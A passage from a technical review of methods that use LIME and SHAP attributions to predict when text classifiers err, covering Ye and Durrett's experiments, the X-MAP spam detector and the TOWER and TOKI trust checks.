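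An even simpler feature would record whether the model took its answer from the final sentence. The misleading sentence always comes last and never contains the right answer, so this feature would catch most successful attacks with no extra computation. None of the 163 features records this. One or two such features may well match LIME's result on this dataset, though they would be useless against an attack that placed its sentence elsewhere.

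Indirect evidence suggests that the identity of the words matters. Sachdeva and colleagues extended the SHAP predictor with a numerical summary of the most influential words in the passage and the answer, taken from the model's internal representations. For a base model trained with extra questions from the language model LLaMA, this raised the area on SQuAD-Adversarial from 84.0 to 87.1. With scaled attention in place of SHAP, the area rose from 78.1 to 84.5. On the other five datasets, adding the summary changed the area by at most 0.3 points in either case. SQuAD-Adversarial is the only one of the six datasets with recurring fake answers, so the predictor may have learned to recognise them, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

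Ye and Durrett also did not test an error predictor that uses a representation of the text itself. They cite one, from *Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021), but do not run it on their own data. That predictor uses an embedding from the final layer of the base model, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the question and passage. On 2,000 examples of the same attack, its accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 52.4% for an enlarged version of the basic features. This gain of 8.7 points is somewhat larger than LIME's gain of 7.1 over the basic set, but the two gains cannot be used to rank the methods because the base models and the amounts of training data differ.

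They also did not shuffle the attributions. Giving each input the attribution sums of another input would keep the number of features and their typical values but break their link to the input. If the gain remained, it would not be due to the explanations. That seems unlikely on SQuAD-Adversarial, where the most important feature is the one the attack's design would lead one to expect. The check would be worthwhile for TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where the gains are only one or two points.

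Finally, the experiment does not test whether the predictor needs LIME. One could mask all the proper nouns in the question at once and record how far the answer's score falls. This takes one extra query instead of 2,048 and measures nearly the same thing as the predictor's most important feature. If this worked as well, the experiment would show that probing the model with altered inputs helps predict errors, and that the choice of attribution method matters much less.

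### Answers that a model writes itself

Current systems mostly generate their answers word by word instead of extracting them from a passage, and this changes what an attribution means. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that a generated word can depend on the prompt and on the words the model has already produced. A score for one of these influences does not measure the other. In Ye and Durrett's experiment, the attribution to the proper nouns in the question explains a single quantity, the score of the extracted answer. For a generated paragraph, whoever computes the attribution has to choose which words to explain and whether to hold the earlier ones fixed.

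Recent work has nevertheless found a pattern like the one in the invented chapel question. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) examines language models that answer from retrieved documents. It computes attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which requires access to the network's internals because it traces a prediction back through them. Words that carry content normally depend on distant parts of the context, while linking words depend more on what comes just before them in the same sentence. When the model makes something up, its content words also depend more on what comes just before them.

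## The same predictor on sentence-pair classification

Ye and Durrett repeated their experiment with a base model that is a true classifier of text pairs. LIME again came first, but by only one or two points, and the task design makes it hard to tell whether even that lead has much to do with predicting errors.

### The tasks and the label for shared words

The base model is RoBERTa trained on MNLI, a collection of 393,000 training pairs. In each pair, the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. RoBERTa gets 87.7% of MNLI's development pairs right. Ye and Durrett then applied it, without further training, to two other tasks, QNLI and MRPC. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes both alongside MNLI as part of a collection of nine language tests. In QNLI, the model sees a SQuAD question and one sentence from the Wikipedia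 paragraph, and must decide whether the sentence contains the answer. In MRPC, it sees two sentences from online news and must decide whether they mean the same thing. Both tasks have only two labels, so Ye and Durrett merged "contradiction" and "neutral" into "non-entailment".

Sentence-pair classification changes the task as well as the text, and the base model performs poorly. It gets 50.5% of QNLI pairs right, where guessing would give 50%, and 57.2% of MRPC pairs, where always answering "paraphrase" would give 65%.

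The error predictor is the same random forest as before, trained on 500 labelled pairs, with results averaged over 20 random splits. The features differ only in that each token now has a label for whether the word occurs in both texts or only one, in addition to its segment and part of speech. Ye and Durrett added this label because word overlap strongly affects what entailment models predict. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) tests for this effect with pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In an invented example, the premise is "The judge thanked the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer thanked the judge". A model that relies on shared words will predict entailment, although the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise.

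The 102 properties are the 100 combinations of segment (two), part of speech (25) and overlap value (two), plus the two whole segments. The simplest trained predictor uses only the probabilities of entailment and contradiction, since the probability of "neutral" follows from them. Adding property counts gives 104 features, and adding attributions as well gives 206. Computing the attributions takes about 512 queries per pair.

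### Accuracies and areas

The areas in this table are AUROC values multiplied by 100, so random guessing scores 50. They can't be compared with the areas under the coverage curve for question answering.

| Error predictor | QNLI accuracy | QNLI area | MRPC accuracy | MRPC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence baseline | 50.5 | 41.2 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Class probabilities (2 features) | 56.7 | 59.5 | 71.5 | 77.9 |
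| With property counts (104) | 74.0 | 82.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 |
| With SHAP (206) | 74.2 | 81.9 | 73.5 | 80.7 |
| With LIME (206) | 75.0 | 82.6 | 73.6 | 81.0 |

Confidence is useless for predicting errors on MRPC and misleading on QNLI, where the base model tends to be more confident when it is wrong. The accuracy the table lists for confidence is nearly the same as the base model's own accuracy, which is the score for accepting every answer.

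On QNLI nearly all of the improvement comes from property counts, which add 17.3 points of accuracy to the class probabilities. On MRPC it comes from the class probabilities, and the counts add 0.3. The attributions then add the following, with the standard deviation over the 20 splits in brackets:

| Gain over property counts | QNLI accuracy | QNLI area | MRPC accuracy | MRPC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
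| LIME | 1.0 (0.4) | 0.7 (0.4) | 1.8 (1.3) | 1.7 (0.9) |
| SHAP | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.4) | 1.7 (1.2) | 1.4 (0.8) |

SHAP does not increase the area under the curve on QNLI, while LIME's gain there is small but fairly consistent. The gains on MRPC are larger but vary much more between splits. If they are roughly normally distributed, LIME fails to improve accuracy on about one MRPC split in twelve. At 512 queries per pair, a one-point gain in accuracy on QNLI requires about 51,000 queries for each additional pair that the predictor judges correctly.

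### How much the shared words give away

Property counts contain no information about the base classifier, so their success on QNLI has to come from the task. SQuAD questions tend to repeat the wording of the sentence that answers them. *NewsQA* (2016) describes a rule that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question, giving more weight to rarer words. The rule finds the answer sentence 79.4% of the time on SQuAD, but only 35.4% on questions about news articles. A similar rule in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018) reaches 81.2% on SQuAD.

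Wang and colleagues knew this and tried to remove the cue when they built QNLI by dropping pairs with little overlap. They also favoured questions for which the most similar sentence in the paragraph was the wrong one, or for which a wrong sentence came a close second. Part of the cue remained. One of their baselines averages the word vectors in each text, which discards word order, and it still scores 72.1% on QNLI. The forest with property counts scores a similar 74.0% after only 500 examples.

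The overlap counts get only a little over halfway from guessing to the 92.0% reached by a RoBERTa model trained on the full QNLI training set. Among other things, they miss the type of answer the question calls for. Ye and Durrett merged all the wh-words into one tag to limit the number of features, so the forest can't distinguish "who" from "when".

Classifiers trained on QNLI itself also rely heavily on shared words. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of the question in pairs that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT classifiers (all since superseded) had labelled correctly. On average, 89% of the predictions stayed the same. In one case they swapped two nouns to produce "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", and the model was 99% confident that a sentence about Phillips managing Apollo answered it. They also found 15 attention heads, out of 144, that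 match similar words across the two texts. Switching these off cut accuracy on the chosen pairs from 100% to 75.5%, whereas switching off 15 random heads lowered it by three points.

Pham and colleagues then computed LIME attributions before and after shuffling. On QNLI, MRPC and two other tasks, the average importance of a word hardly changed. This matters because attributions add little information beyond word counts unless they vary with context. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the examples were ones whose label had stayed the same through five shuffles, and the models, unlike Ye and Durrett's, had been trained on the target tasks.

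MRPC has the same weakness. *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (2022) reports that its non-paraphrases share fewer words than its paraphrases. *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases* (2017) describes an artificial bias in the collection towards pairs with many words and phrases in common, and finds that a simple model based on overlap is very competitive. Even so, property counts add little on MRPC, probably because an entailment model already responds to overlap, so its class probabilities reflect it. The model's errors on MRPC may also come largely from a threshold set for strict entailment, where the human annotators accepted rough equivalence, and five hundred labelled pairs are more than enough to adjust that threshold.

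### When finding the error means finding the answer

With two labels, every error predictor is also a classifier for the original task. Write the labels as 0 and 1, and let $c(x)$ be the error predictor's verdict, with 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". Keep the base classifier's answer when the verdict is "right" and flip it when the verdict is "wrong":

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } c(x) = 1 \\ 1 - f(x) & \text{if } c(x) = 0. \end{cases}$$

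Then $h(x) = y$ exactly when $c(x) = t$, so the new classifier $h$ is as accurate as the error predictor. Conversely, any classifier $h$ for the task can be turned into an error predictor that declares $f$ right whenever $h$ and $f$ agree. This predictor is exactly as accurate as $h$ and uses no information about $f$ beyond the label $f$ gave.

Ye and Durrett use this equivalence to justify reporting ordinary classification scores, but it also means that their LIME predictor's 75% accuracy on QNLI is the accuracy of a QNLI classifier. A forest could reach most of that accuracy by learning that sentences sharing many nouns with the question contain the answer, and then checking which label the base model gave.

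If the base model nearly always gives the same label, even the check is unnecessary. Its 50.5% accuracy on QNLI is about what a model would get by always answering "non-entailment". That would be a natural answer for these pairs, since a question asserts nothing that could be true or false. The base model would then be wrong exactly when the sentence contains the answer.

"Error prediction" is probably the wrong name for this. The term suggests a classifier that is usually right and a second model that detects its errors. A classifier at chance has no reliable behaviour to depart from, and nobody would deploy it in the hope of catching the half of its predictions that are wrong. It would be more sensible to use the forest as the classifier and discard the base model's labels.

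The same knowledge of the task is also less useful for predicting errors when the base classifier is more accurate. Suppose a second classifier is right 80% of the time, whether or not the base classifier is right, and flags every disagreement as an error. If the base classifier is 50% accurate, the second flags half of the inputs, and 80% of the flags are real errors. If the base classifier is 95% accurate, the second flags 23% of the inputs, and only 17% of the flags are real errors. So we can't infer much from a good score on QNLI about how well the forest would predict the errors of a classifier accurate enough to use.

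LIME's extra point could still be real. The base model may respond to related words that don't match exactly, such as "manage" and "managed", and its attributions could pass some of that information to the forest. The forest would then be using the attributions to help solve QNLI, which is a legitimate use but different from learning when the model fails.

With more than two labels, someone who knows the right answer can still tell whether the base model is wrong, but someone who knows only that the model is wrong cannot tell which of the remaining labels is right.

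### Features the forest relied on

Ye and Durrett list the five most important features for each task, in order:

| QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|
| Attribution to shared nouns in the hypothesis | Highest probability |
| Count of shared nouns in the hypothesis | Attribution to the whole premise |
| Count of shared nouns in the premise | Attribution to the whole hypothesis |
| Attribution to unshared nouns in the premise | Attribution to unshared proper nouns in the hypothesis |
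| Highest probability | Attribution to shared symbols in the premise |

They conclude that attribution features generally matter more than counts. The ranking is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an attribution sum is partly a count. If every shared noun has an attribution of about 0.1, three shared nouns give 0.3 and five give 0.5, and a forest can split on either feature with the same effect. The first three QNLI features probably all measure roughly the same thing, the number of nouns the two texts share. An attribution feature can therefore rank first in a forest that would do almost as well without it. Indeed, removing all 102 attribution features lowers accuracy by only one point.

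The MRPC list has a similar problem. The attributions to the two sentences together roughly reproduce the base model's score, up to a constant, so the top three features largely restate the model's output. The only information they add is how the score divides between the two sentences. Shared symbols rank fifth, which is odd and looks more like a quirk of a small news collection than a sign of sound reasoning.

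### Smaller training sets and transfer

Ye and Durrett also trained the predictors on 100 and 300 pairs. The figures are areas under the curve. Those for 500 pairs come from the same comparison, where LIME's figure on QNLI is 82.8 instead of 82.6.

| Training pairs | QNLI: class probabilities | QNLI: property counts | QNLI: LIME | MRPC: class probabilities | MRPC: property counts | MRPC: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
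| 100 | 56.4 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 76.1 |
| 300 | 58.1 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 76.8 | 77.5 | 79.9 |
| 500 | 59.5 | 82.0 | 82.8 | 77.9 | 79.3 | 81.0 |

On QNLI, the forest has learned the main cue after 100 pairs, and LIME makes no difference at that size. MRPC gives the best evidence for attributions in this half of the study. With 100 pairs, LIME leads property counts by 6.7 points. This lead somewhat overstates LIME's benefit, because 102 counts are too many for 100 examples and make the forest perform worse than the two class probabilities alone. LIME beats those probabilities by 2.4 points, even though its predictor includes the same harmful counts plus another 102 features. On MRPC, then, attributions do seem to help a predictor that has very few labels.

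The predictors did not transfer between QNLI and MRPC. Ye and Durrett mention this in a footnote, without figures, and suggest that the tasks are too different. The two-label argument may provide a more specific reason. Many shared words favour the positive label in both tasks, so a rule about $y$ might well have transferred, but the forest learns a rule about $t$. If the base model labels most QNLI pairs "non-entailment" and labels MRPC pairs with many shared words "entailment", then many shared words would be a sign of an error on QNLI but of a correct prediction on MRPC. Counting the base model's labels on each task would be enough to check this.

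### Fine-tuning on the same 500 pairs

The same 500 pairs give better results when they are used to train a language model directly. Ye and Durrett fine-tuned RoBERTa on them from two starting points, the general language model and the version already trained on MNLI.

| Use of the 500 pairs | QNLI accuracy | MRPC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forest with LIME | 74.9 | 73.6 |
| Fine-tuning the MNLI model | 80.7 | 79.1 |
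| Fine-tuning plain RoBERTa | 81.2 | 79.8 |
| Full training set instead of 500 pairs | 92.0 | 87.2 |

The model that had not been trained on MNLI did slightly better than the one that had, so the base classifier's training did not help on these two tasks.

Ye and Durrett set fine-tuning apart from their own method because it needs access to the model. This is true for question answering, where plain RoBERTa fine-tuned on 500 questions reached an average F1 of only 35 to 55, so fine-tuning was useful only with the trained model's weights. With two labels, fine-tuning doesn't need that access, because anyone can download RoBERTa, fine-tune it on the 500 pairs, and flag the base classifier's answer whenever its label differs from RoBERTa's. By the argument above, this error predictor is 81.2% accurate on QNLI and 79.8% on MRPC, about six points better than the LIME forest on both tasks. It also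 works when the base classifier is a closed service, and it needs one query to that classifier per pair instead of 512.

Ye and Durrett reasonably blame LIME's poor results against fine-tuning on the base model's near-total failure. They still count the sentence-pair results as support for their main hypothesis, and answer the question in their title with a "yes". That answer is right if the question is whether attributions can improve a forest that already has class probabilities and property counts, since LIME does so on both tasks and SHAP on one. But someone deciding whether to use attributions at all should, on these two tasks, use the labels to train a small classifier instead.

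### Knowledge of the model or of the question

Researchers have since had the same problem with large language models. They train predictors of whether a model will answer correctly, but a good score may reflect information about the model or only about the questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field and marks other correct answers as false. A predictor that learns which topics have such incomplete labels can score well without any information about the model.

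In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to judge their own and each other's answers to exam questions. Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's knowing more of the right answers. As on QNLI, the stronger solver looked like a better error predictor. When they hid the answers, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. This near-tie is not very informative, because Llama gets 78.3% of such questions right, so always predicting success would have done about as well.

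In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of knowledge. They predicted whether three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters would answer questions correctly, using internal representations of the question from either the model itself or another one. Over all questions, the other model's representations mostly worked as well. But the models largely got the same questions right and wrong, including about 80% of factual ones, so a predictor could use one model's difficulties as a stand-in for another's. On questions where only one of the two models was right, a model's own representations predicted its correctness better by roughly 5% for factual questions, and no better for mathematics.

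Ye and Durrett's experiment has no such control, but one would be easy to add. One could train a second entailment classifier and give the forest its LIME attributions instead of the base classifier's. If the forest then predicts the base classifier's errors just as well, the one or two points come from information about the sentences. If it does worse, especially on pairs where only one of the two classifiers is right, the base classifier's attributions carry information about that classifier itself.

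## Finding misclassified spam and phishing messages from SHAP profiles

Ye and Durrett's forests learn from labelled mistakes, which are scarce when a classifier is accurate. In *X-MAP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to detect errors without them. They average the SHAP attributions of messages that a spam filter classified correctly, and treat a large distance from this average as a sign of error. At least one of their filters is simple enough for an exact formula to give its SHAP values, and the formula shows that these values differ little from word counts.

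### From words to topic profiles

X-MAP has four stages, the first of which is training the base classifier. Zhang and colleagues use logistic regression, a support vector machine and Naive Bayes. Each message is represented by 10,017 numbers, of which 7,000 stand for words, 3,000 for phrases and 17 for structural features such as length and the number of digits. The word and phrase values are TF-IDF scores, which multiply a term's count in the message by a factor that is larger for terms that few messages contain.

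In the second stage, SHAP gives each feature $j$ of message $i$ an attribution $\phi_{ij}$, which X-MAP splits by sign:

$$S^{+}_{ij} = \max(\phi_{ij}, 0), \qquad S^{-}_{ij} = \max(-\phi_{ij}, 0).$$

The first part is evidence for spam and the second for a legitimate message. In each direction, X-MAP keeps 200 features (130 words, 60 phrases and 10 structural features) that rank highest on a mix of typical size and frequency.

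The third stage groups these features into ten topics by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers, here messages by features, as the product of two smaller tables. One of these lists how strongly each feature belongs to each topic, and features that tend to contribute to the same messages end up together. X-MAP uses the factorisation only to assign each feature to its strongest topic, so the topics serve the same purpose as parts of speech in Ye and Durrett's work. For each message, it adds up the evidence within each topic and divides by the total, which gives ten shares that sum to 1. The average over all correctly flagged spam (the true positives), rescaled in the same way, is the reference profile for spam predictions. The profile for legitimate predictions is calculated in the same way from correctly passed messages (the true negatives).

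The last stage measures how far a message's shares $p$ are from the reference profile $q$ for its predicted class, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_m p_m \log_2\frac{p_m}{r_m} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_m q_m \log_2\frac{q_m}{r_m}, \qquad r_m = \frac{p_m+q_m}{2}.$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the two profiles are identical and 1 when they have no topic in common. A higher divergence counts as a higher risk of error.

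### A divergence worked out

This example uses three topics instead of ten: prizes ("claim", "prize"), reply instructions ("txt", "call") and urgency ("urgent", "now"). Suppose correctly flagged spam has an average profile of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and the classifier flags the three messages below.

| Message | Prizes | Reply | Urgency | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Txt or call now to claim your prize" (spam) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
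| "Urgent, call me now" (from a friend) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| "Claim your prize" (spam) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.31 |

For the friend's message, the midpoint $r$ is (0.25, 0.3, 0.45). The two sums in the formula are 0.547 and 0.449, and their average gives a divergence of 0.50. The method works here, since the one false alarm has the highest divergence.

X-MAP divides the SHAP attributions by their total, which keeps their proportions but discards their sum, and that sum would reveal the classifier's confidence. If every attribution in a message were ten times as large, the message's divergence would be the same.

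Divergence can be high even for the most typical spam, such as the third message, which scores 0.31. This happens because the average profile combines several topics, while a short message may cover only one. Divergence therefore partly measures how many kinds of spam vocabulary a message contains, and counting its distinct spam words might give a similar ranking.

### The messages

The main dataset is the *SMS Spam Collection* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2012), a public set of 5,574 text messages, of which only 747 are spam. A Singapore collection, written mostly by students ("Ok lar... Joking wif u oni..."), supplies 70% of the legitimate messages, while a British complaints forum supplies at least 57% of the spam. A classifier can therefore label many of the messages correctly by recognising Singaporean English.

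Zhang and colleagues then balanced the classes with messages written by a language model. If they added only spam, enough to match the 4,827 legitimate messages, about 85% of the spam was machine-written. Correctly flagged spam would then be mostly machine-written, while false alarms would all be human-written. A method that picked up the language model's phrasing would therefore seem good at detecting false alarms. Separate results for the original messages would show whether this happened, but the study doesn't report them.

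The second dataset joins two email collections, Ling and Nigerian Fraud. *Curated Datasets and Feature Analysis for Phishing Email Detection with Machine Learning* (Champa, Rabbi and Zibran, 2024) describes the Ling emails as dating from 2000 and covering topics of interest to linguists. *Why Phishing Emails Escape Detection* (2024), by the same researchers, counts 2,401 legitimate emails and 458 scams in their cleaned version of Ling, and 3,331 scams and no legitimate emails in Nigerian Fraud. All the legitimate emails in the joint dataset therefore come from Ling, and nearly nine tenths of the original scams come from Nigerian Fraud. This makes the dataset a fairly easy test of a phishing filter, because a call for papers reads very differently from an offer of a share in a frozen bank account.

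Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) list both collections among eight that phishing research has overused. In *E-PhishGen*, they find that most detectors are nearly perfect when trained and tested on the same dataset but do worse when tested on a different one. Easy data are awkward for studying errors because classifiers make few on them. Zhang and colleagues partly compensate by testing on half of each dataset instead of the usual fifth. They give no figures for the emails and say only that the divergences follow the same pattern as for text messages.

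### Spam predictions and legitimate predictions

Wrong predictions do have higher average divergence than right ones:

| Classifier | Flagged as spam: right | Flagged as spam: wrong | Passed as legitimate: right | Passed as legitimate: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Support vector machine | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

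The abstract reports a gap of "at least two times", which holds for messages flagged as spam. For passed messages, the ratio is only 1.8 with the support vector machine and 1.7 with Naive Bayes. The ratios also depend on how Zhang and colleagues computed the divergence, which they don't specify. SciPy's standard function, for example, returns the square root of the divergence. Taking the square root changes the ratios but not the rankings, so AUROC stays the same.

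The paper compares X-MAP with three published detectors, DOCTOR, ODIN and REL-U, that use only the classifier's output probabilities. With two classes, one probability determines the other, so all three detectors gave the same results and are equivalent to the confidence baseline. X-MAP has eight versions. The plain one compares topic shares as described above, and the others first convert the shares into some measure of uncertainty. The table gives AUROC, followed by the percentage of correct predictions that a detector must reject to catch 95% of the errors. The X-MAP figures in each row are for the version with the highest AUROC in that row.

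| Classifier and prediction | Best X-MAP version | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, spam | 0.976 / 9% | 0.937 / 63% |
| Logistic regression, legitimate | 0.881 / 36% | 0.937 / 22% |
| Support vector machine, spam | 0.957 / 24% | 0.973 / 12% |
| Support vector machine, legitimate | 0.803 / 74% | 0.903 / 34% |
| Naive Bayes, spam | 0.948 / 45% | 0.982 / 15% |
| Naive Bayes, legitimate | 0.728 / 91% | 0.864 / 48% |

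Confidence does better than X-MAP in five of the six rows, even with eight attempts per row for X-MAP. The exception is when logistic regression flags a message as spam. Catching nearly all the false alarms there means rejecting 63% of the correct flags if confidence is used, but only 9% if X-MAP is used. Some of these false alarms must have very high confidence but profiles that still look wrong, and an error predictor is most useful in such cases.

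The size of this gain is uncertain. The best-scoring version replaces each topic's share with a measure of how evenly the evidence spreads over that topic and the two most similar to it. Zhang and colleagues don't give the exact formula and seem to have chosen this version by its test results. The plain version scores 0.941 on the same messages, hardly better than confidence, and has to reject 40% of the correct flags. They also use only one split of the data and don't estimate how much the figures would vary with another, even though a threshold that catches 95% of the errors depends on the few that are hardest to catch.

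Their explanation for the weaker results on passed messages is plausible. Missed spam often contains no strong or coherent spam vocabulary, so its profile shows little sign that it is spam.

### Recovery and leakage in the repair layer

Zhang and colleagues also use X-MAP to correct another detector. A confidence-type detector first rejects enough messages to catch 95% of the errors, but it also rejects many correct predictions. X-MAP then re-accepts the rejected messages whose profiles look normal. Recovery is the share of rejected correct predictions that X-MAP re-accepts, and leakage is the share of rejected errors that it re-accepts. The table shows results for the plain version, with totals calculated from the published rates and counts.

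| Classifier | Correct predictions rejected | Recovered | Errors rejected | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 957 | 903 (94%) | 506 | 78 (15%) |
| Support vector machine | 3,055 | 2,631 (86%) | 188 | 100 (53%) |
| Naive Bayes | 3,204 | 3,038 (95%) | 281 | 214 (76%) |

This works well for logistic regression, where the system still catches about 80% of all errors and now rejects only 54 correct predictions. For Naive Bayes, it lets through most of the errors the detector had caught, so only about 23% of the errors remain caught. The three versions that reach the 97% recovery cited in the abstract are all for Naive Bayes, and they leak between 51% and 68% of the errors, although the abstract calls the leakage "moderate". One version recovers 87% and leaks 21% with the support vector machine, but recovers only 19% with logistic regression.

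The study scores each result by subtracting leaked errors from recovered predictions, so it weights the two equally. By that measure, re-accepting every rejected message is often better than using X-MAP. For the support vector machine, re-accepting everything scores 3,055 − 188 = 2,867, while the best of the eight X-MAP versions scores 2,699. For Naive Bayes, it scores 2,923, which beats six of the eight. X-MAP clearly wins only for logistic regression, where its plain version scores 825 and re-accepting everything scores 451.

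Loosening the confidence detector's threshold would also restore correct predictions while letting some errors through, and it needs no SHAP values. A fairer test would loosen that threshold until the detector caught the same share of errors as the repaired system, then compare how many correct predictions each rejects. Without that comparison, the repair results don't establish that the SHAP profiles add information beyond the confidence scores.

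As further evidence, Zhang and colleagues report AUROC values for X-MAP on rejected messages alone. But for logistic regression, five of the eight versions have the same figures on these messages as on the full test set, on every measure and to four decimal places. Two different sets of messages are very unlikely to give identical results, so some of the numbers are probably copying errors.

### SHAP values of a linear classifier

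As Lundberg and Lee showed, the SHAP values of a linear model are shifted and rescaled word counts when the words are independent. This applies to logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of spam, a score that rises with the probability:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the TF-IDF value of word $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. Let $\mu_j$ be the word's average value over the reference data, and treat the words as independent. If one knows only the values of the words in a set $S$, the best guess for each of the others is its average, so the expected score is

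$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j \mu_j .$$

Learning the value of one more word $j$ replaces $w_j\mu_j$ with $w_j x_j$. The score therefore changes by $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, whichever words were known before. A Shapley value is a weighted average of such changes, with weights that sum to 1, and the average of a constant is the constant:

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j).$$

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives this proof. SHAP's documentation gives the same formula for LinearExplainer, which Zhang and colleagues used for logistic regression. For sparse data such as word counts, LinearExplainer supports only this formula. The formula changes for correlated features, but LinearExplainer still applies a fixed transformation to the feature values.

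Suppose "claim" has a weight of 4 and an average value of 0.02. In a message where its value is 0.32, its attribution is 4 × (0.32 − 0.02) = 1.2. In every message without the word, its attribution is 4 × (0 − 0.02) = −0.08.

Words that are absent from a text therefore get attributions too. In SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, a worked example on film reviews, the absence of "bad" is evidence for a positive review. In X-MAP, unless the reference is an empty text, each spam word missing from a message adds a small fixed amount to the evidence that the message is legitimate. All messages that contain none of the selected words and phrases then get the same contribution from them. This may partly explain why correctly passed messages have such similar profiles, with an average divergence of 0.05 compared with 0.21 for correctly flagged spam.

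The formula also shows which error predictors could benefit from SHAP values. A decision tree can divide the messages in exactly the same ways using $\phi_j$ as using $x_j$, so a random forest trained on the attributions for individual words would make the same predictions as one trained on TF-IDF values. An unpenalised linear predictor would also do equally well on either, because it can absorb $w_j$ into its own coefficients. Results can differ only for methods that depend on the scale of the features, such as those that add features together or measure distances between messages, and X-MAP does both. Any advantage it has with logistic regression must therefore come from weighting and grouping the words, since the attributions contain no further information about the message.

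Weighting can still help an error predictor that has few labelled mistakes to learn from. But the weights are the classifier's coefficients, which anyone with the model can read without SHAP.

The same formula may have been available for the other two classifiers, a support vector machine and Naive Bayes. A support vector machine for text is often linear, and the usual form of Naive Bayes is linear in word counts on the log-odds scale. Zhang and colleagues instead used KernelExplainer, which estimates SHAP values by sampling. According to SHAP's documentation, its default setting would evaluate the model about 22,000 times for each message of this size. Recent versions also keep only the ten most important features per message by default. Zhang and colleagues don't report their settings, but if they used this default, their profiles leave out every other feature, which could help explain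 why X-MAP did worse with these classifiers.

### The missing bag-of-words comparison

All the baselines in the study use the classifier's output probabilities. Zhang and colleagues did not train an error predictor on the words themselves or test their method on anything but SHAP values. The 0.976 for logistic regression therefore shows that word-level information can find false alarms that confidence misses, but not that SHAP is needed to extract that information.

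The most direct check would be to repeat the last three stages on the same data, grouping messages into ten topics, averaging their profiles and measuring divergence, but with raw TF-IDF values instead of the attributions. If the results were as good, comparing a message with typical ones would be enough to explain them. If they were worse, the classifier's weights would matter, and a second run on the same data could test whether multiplying by the coefficients is enough without subtracting the averages.

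An ordinary spam filter would be another useful baseline, since with two classes any second filter can serve as an error predictor. The study already contains a suitable one, the support vector machine. Judging by the counts from the repair experiment, it made about 200 errors, while logistic regression made about 530 with the same 10,017 features. Logistic regression is the least accurate of the three classifiers and the only one on which X-MAP beat confidence. Replacing it with the support vector machine would avoid about 330 errors without any SHAP values.

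## Checking whether the influential words fit the predicted class

The error predictor for question answering learned from labelled mistakes which word types matter, and X-MAP compares each message with typical ones. A simpler method is to check whether the most influential words relate to the predicted class. If they don't, the prediction is suspect, as with the classifier that recognised posts about atheism by the word "Posting".

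A person can spot such a case at a glance. Two related tools, TOWER and TOKI, are designed to automate the check with word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers derived from the contexts in which a word occurs, so words with similar contexts get similar lists.

### TOWER compares words with the class name

Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues (2024) built TOWER, the earlier of the two, in *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers*. It takes LIME's most influential words and measures how close each word's embedding is to that of the class name. If the words are related to the class name, TOWER labels the prediction trustworthy.

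TOWER was tuned without human labels, using about 1,600 classifiers trained on increasingly noisy data, on the assumption that noisier data lead to worse reasons. Its scores did fall when, for example, the same irrelevant sentence was added to a growing share of the texts in a class. They matched human judgments much less well. Human raters judged 328 explanations of correct predictions and found 293 trustworthy, 21 untrustworthy and 14 undecidable. TOWER flagged about half of the 21, but only 14% of its "untrustworthy" labels matched the raters'. It labelled as trustworthy 40% of the explanations that the raters trusted.

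Part of the trouble was that class names such as "positive" and "negative" are so general that few words are clearly related to them. TOWER also processes each word separately, so it can't account for the "not" in "not good".

### How TOKI reaches a verdict

TOKI replaces the class name with a list of keywords for each class. Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, a paper published in its final form in July 2025, argue that words are often related only through other words. "Extension" has no obvious connection with "computer", but it is closely related to "file", which is related to "computer". TOKI builds its keyword list once per class:

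1. It runs LIME on the training texts that the classifier labels correctly, and pools the influential words.
2. It groups the pooled words into clusters with similar embeddings.
3. It keeps the clusters whose average embedding is close enough to the class name. The words in these clusters become the keywords.

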